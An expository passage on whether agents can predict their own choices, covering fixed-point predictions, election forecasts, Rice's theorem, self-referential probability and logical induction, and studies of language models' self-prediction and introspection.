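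This seems right. An oracle and a defiant box could exist in the same universe as long as the oracle did not announce its prediction or the box broke down. The limits Ismael describes are real, but they apply equally to predictions nobody hears, and removing them would not help the predictor in the referendum.

### When an announced prediction is true

Let *f* be the agent's response, so that announcing P leads to the choice *f*(P). An announcement is true if P = *f*(P), which makes it a fixed point, like a true report of the number of 1s in a memory. An agent choosing between 0 and 1 can respond in only four ways:

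| Agent | Choice if told 0 | Choice if told 1 | True announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conforms | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Defies | 1 | 0 | none |
| Always chooses 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always chooses 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rummens and Cuypers regard the conforming agent as an exception and say that equations of the form P = *f*(P) will generally have no solution. The table suggests the opposite, since three of its four responses have a solution. With *n* options there are *n*ⁿ possible responses. In (*n* − 1)ⁿ of them, every announcement leads the agent to choose a different option, so no announcement is true. These make up 35% of the responses when there are ten options, and less than 37% for any number of options.

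Counting possible responses does not show how common each one is among real agents. But many predictions make no difference to what people do, as in the last two rows. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of someone predicting that you will help your neighbour fix a shed tomorrow. If you see no good reason not to, you will probably help. They call the ability to accept or reject a prediction "take-it-or-leave-it control", and they deny that being predictable makes a choice unfree.

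Goldman imagined a "book of life" that correctly tells a person's whole story, including how they read the book. Such a book would have to be a fixed point, meaning that it stays correct given everything the reader does in response to it. Rummens and Cuypers accept that one could exist in some universe, but consider it a curiosity. A short book about a reader who rarely changes their mind would be much easier to write than a complete one.

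#### Forecasting an election

If the prediction is a quantity and the response to it has no jumps, there is always an announcement that will come true. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made this point about public forecasts in 1954, and Herbert Simon applied it to elections the same year. Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will get a share *p* of the vote, and the candidate then gets *f*(*p*), where both shares are between 0 and 1.

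1. If the pollster announces 0, the result cannot be lower than the forecast, so *f*(*p*) − *p* is zero or more.
2. If the pollster announces 1, the result cannot be higher than the forecast, so *f*(*p*) − *p* is zero or less.
3. As *p* goes from 0 to 1, this difference changes without jumping, so it must be exactly zero somewhere. At that value of *p*, the forecast is true.

For example, suppose some of the candidate's supporters stay at home when the candidate looks safe, so that *f*(*p*) = 0.7 − 0.4*p*. If the pollster announces 70%, the candidate gets 42%. If the pollster announces 42%, the candidate gets 53.2%. To find a true forecast, the pollster solves *p* = 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5. If the pollster announces 50%, the candidate gets 50%.

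Here the pollster could also find the answer by repeated correction, because each correction multiplies the forecast's distance from 50% by 0.4. That method does not always work. If the response were *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, a forecast of 70% would lead to 30%, and 30% would lead back to 70%. The corrections would alternate forever, although 50% would still be a true forecast.

The pollster has to know how voters respond to forecasts, which is harder to find out than how they intend to vote. Even a true forecast may differ from what would have happened without one. For example, the candidate might have got 60% if the pollster had said nothing.

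With these numbers, no forecast that names a winner can be true, because any forecast above 50% leads to a result below 50%, and vice versa. On the question of whether the candidate will win, the electorate behaves like the defiant voter. The pollster can be right only by forecasting exactly 50%.

The predictor in the referendum might try the same escape by announcing a probability *q* that the vote will be 1. If the voter responded by voting 1 with probability 1 − *q*, announcing 0.5 would be correct. But if the voter votes 0 on hearing 0.5 or more and 1 on hearing anything less, their response jumps at 0.5 and no announced probability is correct. The true probability is always 0 or 1, but this voter votes 1 on hearing 0 and votes 0 on hearing 1.

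### An agent that hears its own predictions

An agent that predicts itself has the prediction in memory as soon as it makes it, so nobody has to show it the slip. Its choice might still not depend on the prediction. Suppose the eight-bit machine gets a ninth bit. Before each tick, it writes 1 in that bit if 5*m* + 3 will leave a remainder of 128 or more, and 0 otherwise. The lamp still depends only on *m*, so the ninth bit always predicts it correctly.

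Whether this machine can predict itself depends on line 2 of its program. If that line is changed to turn the lamp on when the ninth bit is 0 and off when it is 1, the prediction will be wrong however the machine calculates the bit. If the line instead turns the lamp on when the bit is 1 and off when it is 0, the prediction will be right even if the machine picks the bit at random.

Takács objects that Rummens and Cuypers considered only predictors separate from the agent they predict, and claims that self-prediction is objectively impossible. The argument adapts MacKay's. If a computer shows a man a prediction of his next decision, reading it changes his brain. His new brain state implies a new prediction, which would change his brain again if he read it, and so on.

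But a change in Peter's brain doesn't necessarily change his decision, so P′ may be the same as P. Takács sometimes writes that a prediction *may* become obsolete once Peter reads it, and sometimes that it *will*. The argument supports only the first claim. Similarly, writing to the ninth bit changes the machine's exact state, but in the first version of the program it doesn't affect the lamp.

Takács also relies on the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who traces the paradox to the halting problem. The proof uses a diagonal argument like the one for the time hierarchy theorem. A program runs a supposed universal predictor on the program's own text, then does the opposite of what is predicted. Gijsbers concludes that even a predictor outside the universe fails if the system it predicts can carry out the same method. Takács reports that Rummens dismissed this in 2024 as a mathematical construct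 with no bearing on physical agents. That dismissal seems too quick, since a computer can run such a program.

Like the time hierarchy theorem, this result rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out self-prediction in every case. Each contrary program defeats only the predictor it was written against, so a different predictor on a faster computer can run it and report the result.

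In *Uncomputability and free will*, Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) draw a much stronger conclusion from a similar construction. They infer that free will requires something "extra-physical" that no machine could simulate. But in their proof, they describe the agent that falsifies predictions about itself as a program. For any predictor someone could actually build, that agent would be a few lines of ordinary code, so it is poor evidence for anything beyond the physical.

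#### Decisions as predictions

Ismael finds something useful in predictions that affect their own truth. Suppose someone asks a machine whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "yes", it is wrong because it didn't display "no", and if it displays "no", it is wrong because it did. But if the question is whether the answer will be "yes", both answers are right. The machine is in the same position as the defying agent in the table when asked the first question, and the conforming agent when asked the second.

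Ismael argues that making a decision is like answering the second question. People who ask themselves what they will decide cannot get it wrong, because whatever they decide is the answer. A conforming agent cannot use evidence to settle which of its two true predictions to make, so it is free to choose the one whose consequences it prefers. Ismael uses this to explain the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's contrast between "I'm going to be sick" and "I'm going to go for a walk". Both are about the speaker's future, but the second expresses an intention and helps to make itself true.

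How far a decision settles what a person will do depends on how reliably that person carries out decisions. Deciding to raise one's right hand in a second almost settles whether one will raise it, but Ismael admits that deciding how much to exercise this month settles less.

Ismael also criticises Lloyd's suggestion that people feel free because they can't find out what they will decide any faster than by deciding. Even if they could, they would take the prediction into account and could act against it. This is a good point about people who respond to predictions about themselves, but the limits on speed still matter for an agent that ignores its predictions, since it has to finish them before it acts.

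### The sealed envelope

A predictor can avoid the problem by keeping the prediction secret until the agent has acted. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) imagines that Alice predicts what Bob will do and puts her prediction in a sealed envelope, which he opens only afterwards. She could also use a cryptographic commitment, a scrambled message that Bob cannot read without a key and that Alice cannot alter once she has sent it. She gives him the key after he has acted.

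Aaronson thinks that if Alice could do this reliably, it would probably change Bob's view of himself as radically as knowing the predictions in advance would. He therefore gives little weight to the fact that agents can defy predictions they hear. Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob, so Aaronson is more interested in whether physics would let her gather enough information about him.

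The envelope removes the paradox because Bob's choice no longer depends on what Alice wrote. Bob could still defy her if he worked out the prediction himself, as in Scriven's version, so Alice's extra computing power helps. She also has to avoid giving the answer away, for instance by looking pleased.

Could Bob seal a prediction from himself? Putting it in an envelope would not be enough, because he would remember what he wrote. A computer could do better if it had one part that predicts and another that chooses:

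1. The predicting part works out what the choosing part will do.
2. It encrypts the answer with a public key, which can lock a message but not unlock it. Someone else holds the private key that unlocks it.
3. It erases the answer and all its working.
4. The choosing part makes its choice, and the other person then hands over the private key.

The computer can then read a correct prediction that was in its own memory before it acted. If the prediction is only 0 or 1, though, the choosing part could encrypt both and see which result matches, so the predicting part has to mix in some random digits and erase its record of them too. The predicting part must also take the same time whatever the answer is, or the choosing part could learn the answer from a clock. Finally, it has to allow for any effect that predicting will have on the choice, such as using up memory that the choosing part needs.

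By the definition used so far, this is self-prediction, because the agent as a whole has the correct answer before it acts. But the part that chooses does not have that answer, so the arrangement is much like having Alice and Bob inside one machine. The predicting part could use its answer before erasing it, for example by ordering the ingredients for the meal the choosing part will pick, provided they arrive after the choice.

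The first version of the nine-bit machine doesn't need to encrypt its prediction, because no line that controls the lamp reads the ninth bit, where the prediction is stored. An agent that can consult all of its memory while it deliberates has no such place to hide a prediction. It can still predict itself correctly whenever knowing the prediction gives it no reason to act differently.

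## What an incomplete self-model can get right

An agent can know something about its future behaviour without knowing exactly what it will do. A self-model that leaves out most of the agent's state, as a coarse-graining does, can still answer some questions with certainty and give good estimates for others. The answers that are certain are easiest to find in the agent's program text.

### Facts an agent can read from its own text

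Suppose a program takes a whole number *n*, does a long calculation and ends like this:

```
x=long_calculation(n)
print(max(0,min(100,x)))
```

The last line prints `x` if `x` is between 0 and 100, 0 if it is smaller, and 100 if it is larger. The recursion theorem lets the program obtain its own text. If it also has an accurate description of what the instructions do, and no other line prints anything, it can deduce without running the calculation that it will never output 101. This holds even if the calculation never finishes, because the program then outputs nothing.

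The prediction also stays true if the program has access to it. If the program set `x` to 101 to contradict the prediction, the last line would print 100.

A program can go further by following ranges of values through its text. Suppose *x* is a whole number from 0 to 9 and the output is *x* × (9 − *x*). Both factors are between 0 and 9, so the output is between 0 and 81 and is never 101. Any output this method rules out is impossible, but the method doesn't rule out every impossible output. It cannot rule out 50, although the largest output is 20, because it doesn't account for one factor shrinking as the other grows.

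### Rice's theorem

A program cannot answer every question of this kind about every program. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that, for any property of what programs output that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly determine from the text of every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of the text itself, such as being under 1,000 characters long, which is easy to check.

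The recursion theorem gives a short proof. For the property of never outputting 101, it goes like this:

1. Suppose some procedure always determines correctly whether a program ever outputs 101.
2. Write a program D that obtains its own text and applies the procedure to it.
3. If the procedure answers "never", D outputs 101. Otherwise, D outputs 0 and stops.
4. The procedure is wrong about D either way.

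For any other property, if the procedure classifies D as having it, D imitates a program that lacks it. Otherwise, D imitates a program that has it.

The proof works only if D can defy every prediction, as the voter does. If D ended with a line limiting its output to between 0 and 100, the answer "never" would be correct, so the theorem does not stop a program with such a line from correctly predicting that it never outputs 101.

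Half of the general question can be answered, because Rice showed that a procedure can list every program that outputs a given number. The procedure runs all programs on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and adds each program to the list when it outputs the number. But if a program has not yet output the number, the procedure cannot in general tell whether it ever will.

Even for programs that always finish, no general method can tell whether a program ever outputs 101. Suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs another program for *n* steps, and outputs 101 if that program has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. It finishes for every *n*, and it outputs 101 for some *n* exactly when the other program eventually stops. A general method for telling whether such programs ever output 101 would therefore solve the halting problem.

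Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." An agent mainly needs to understand one program, its own, and its designer can write that program so that the important facts about it are easy to read. But those facts may be weak. If a mistake makes the long calculation give 5,000, the program will output 100, which is in the right range but may be useless.

### A sentence about one's own probability

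Agents also have uncertain beliefs and can have beliefs about them. Let G be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half". Suppose an agent always knows its own probabilities exactly.

1. If its probability for G is below one half, G is true. The agent knows this, so its probability for G should be 1, which is not below one half.
2. If its probability for G is one half or more, G is false. The agent knows this too, so its probability should be 0, which is below one half.

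*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* shows that the laws of probability can conflict with introspection, the principle that an agent is certain of its own probabilities. Under both, an agent cannot consistently assign any probability to certain sentences about their own probability. The paper restates introspection in terms of truth, which makes the principle consistent.

Another solution is to let the agent be slightly unsure of its own probabilities. Suppose it reads its probability *p* for G with a random error, spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, and sets *p* to the chance that *p* plus such an error is below one half. When *p* is between 0.49 and 0.51, that chance is (0.51 − *p*)/0.02. The agent therefore needs

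*p* = (0.51 − *p*)/0.02,

which gives *p* = 0.5. At that value, the agent thinks it equally likely that its probability is just below one half or not, so a probability of one half is the right one to have.

Any margin of error, however small, removes the contradiction, because the chance no longer jumps from 1 to 0 at one half. A consistent value therefore exists, as it did for the pollster's forecast.

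#### Certainty about open intervals

The logician Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form a version of "this sentence is not true". In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that such a language can still contain a function for its own probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosted the workshop where they worked on the result and published an excerpt in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

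Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, gives the rule that the probabilities satisfy. For every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*,

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P('φ') < *b*) = 1.

Here P(φ) is the probability that the system gives to φ, and P('φ') is the system's own term for that probability. The rule means that if the probability really is between *a* and *b*, the system is certain that it is. The interval is open, meaning that it excludes its endpoints. For the sentence G, there are three cases:

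- If P(G) were 0.3, the system would be certain that it was between 0.2 and 0.4. It would then be certain that G was true, and P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were 0.7, the system would be certain that it was between 0.6 and 0.8. It would then be certain that G was false, and P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) is 0.5, the system is certain that it is between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on. Every such interval includes values on both sides of one half, so the system can remain unsure about G.

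Only the third case is consistent. If the rule allowed intervals that include their endpoints, the system would be certain that P(G) was exactly 0.5 and therefore that G was false, and the contradiction would return. An external observer can see that P(G) is 0.5 and that G is false, but the system could not become certain of this without making G true.

In the comments, one of the draft's authors called this a modest limitation, since programmers already avoid relying on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

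Each possible assignment of probabilities has a list of true statements about which intervals its values lie in. The proof shows that at least one assignment is a fixed point, meaning that it gives probability 1 to every statement on its own list, but it does not show how to compute that assignment. The system also cannot be certain that it obeys the rule in general, because that certainty leads to a contradiction.

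Consistent beliefs about oneself do not guarantee good decisions, either. One comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives an example using the sentence H, "my probability for H is below 0.1", to which the agent must assign probability 0.1. Option A pays 10 if H is false and nothing if it is true, while option B always pays 5. Option A seems to be worth 9 on average. But the rule allows an agent that is certain it will choose B to believe that H would probably be true if it chose A. The agent then values A at less than 5 and chooses B, as it expected.

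### A reasoner that learns about its own beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a reasoner, called a logical inductor, that a computer could in principle run. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. The probabilities act as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The defining requirement is that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Because the inductor is itself a computation, statements about its probabilities are also mathematical statements, and traders can bet on them.

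Suppose that on each day *n* the inductor considers some statement φₙ, and also the claim that its probability for φₙ on that day is between 0.6 and 0.8. Garrabrant and co-authors proved that its beliefs about such claims become nearly correct. For any margin δₙ that shrinks towards zero and is easy to compute, there is an error εₙ that also shrinks towards zero, such that:

- if its probability for φₙ is between 0.6 + δₙ and 0.8 − δₙ, it gives the claim a probability above 1 − εₙ;
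- if its probability for φₙ is at most 0.6 − δₙ or at least 0.8 + δₙ, it gives the claim a probability below εₙ.

When the probability is within δₙ of 0.6 or 0.8, the theorem promises nothing.

These beliefs are about the inductor's probabilities on the same day, whereas Wolpert's computer could record its exact state only afterwards. The inductor can have accurate beliefs about its current probabilities because it sets the day's prices together, by searching for prices close to a fixed point, and because it needs to be right only to within a margin. The theorem doesn't give a date by which the errors will be small, so the inductor may be badly wrong about a particular statement on a given day. The search also tries possible prices one after another, which would be far too slow in practice.

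The market price of the sentence G behaves similarly. Suppose each day has its own version of G, and a share pays $1 if that day's price is below 50 cents. If the price were 40 cents, traders would know the share would pay out and would buy it. If it were 60 cents, they would know the share was worthless and would sell. The price therefore approaches 50 cents over time, until no efficient trader can tell which side of 50 cents it is on. Each day's sentence is still either true or false, and anyone can find out which by calculating that day's price to enough decimal places. Traders cannot exploit this because their strategies must change continuously with the price, so they cannot buy at every price below 50 cents and suddenly sell at 50.

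A logical inductor also learns about programs without running them to the end. Given an easily computed list of programs that all eventually stop, it learns to expect, by day *n*, that the *n*th program will stop, even if that would take much longer than *n* days. This is consistent with the undecidability of the halting problem because the inductor has no general method that is always right. It learns patterns, and a particular program may not fit one.

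Its beliefs about its future beliefs are reasonable too. In the long run, the probability it gives a statement today matches the probability it expects, on average, to give that statement on a chosen later day. If it learns that it will later be more than 95% sure of something, it becomes about 95% sure now. But it does not always defer to its future beliefs. Given a version of G about the probability it will assign to that sentence next week, it correctly concludes that the sentence is false if it supposes that this probability will be at least one half.

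### Do language models predict themselves better than others can?

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training. It cannot read these numbers the way a program can read its own text, but it can still answer questions about what it would do. Researchers have tested whether models have privileged access to themselves, meaning that a model has information about its own behaviour that another model could not learn from the same records.

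Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models questions such as whether they would continue the sequence 1, 4, 6 with an even or an odd number. They trained one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, in the same mix. They then tested both on new kinds of prompts, without letting them write out any reasoning.

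| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on a different model's answers, without retraining it to predict its own behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

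The advantage was limited to simple questions. The models could not predict features of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change an answer when challenged. Its predictions were right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were right 76.5% of the time.

Later tests of other kinds of self-knowledge, however, found that models had no advantage in judging themselves. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues found in 2025 that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could report their temperature, a setting that controls how random their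 output is, and compared them with other models given the same prompt and text. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. Some of the models might have benefited from seeing their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in a model family that doesn't produce any.

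*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how often they would behave in certain ways across a range of tests. When the models had records of their past behaviour, their predictions correlated at only 0.19 with what they did, where 1 would be perfect. An outside model with the same records reached 0.28. For general tendencies like these, the useful information seems to be in the records, and a model has no advantage in predicting itself.

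Binder and colleagues suggest that their models succeeded by simulating themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its answer to "Near the summits of Mount" might first work out internally that it would answer "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models fail on long answers, which they cannot work out internally before replying. But a model cannot simulate itself in full, because it has a fixed number of layers of calculation for each piece of text it produces, and a complete run would use all of them, leaving none to find the letter. At most, the earlier layers could compute "Fuji" and the later ones could find the letter.

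In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) agree that the results are consistent with self-simulation. They count self-simulation as privileged access, but not as evidence that a model monitors its internal states, because the model could use the answer "Fuji" without representing it as its own. They also re-examined tests in which models seemed to predict labels based on their internal states, and found that simple classifiers could do as well from the input alone.

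A model could also predict its own answers without simulating itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. If Llama associates that phrase with Fuji, the association can shape both its answer and its prediction, and a near-copy of Llama might predict Llama's answer just as well.

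Binder and colleagues measured only behaviour, so they could not tell these explanations apart. Their results are good evidence that a model can use something beyond the records to predict its own short answers, but they do not establish that it does so by simulating itself. Learned associations could be enough, since the model has the same ones when it predicts an answer as when it gives one.
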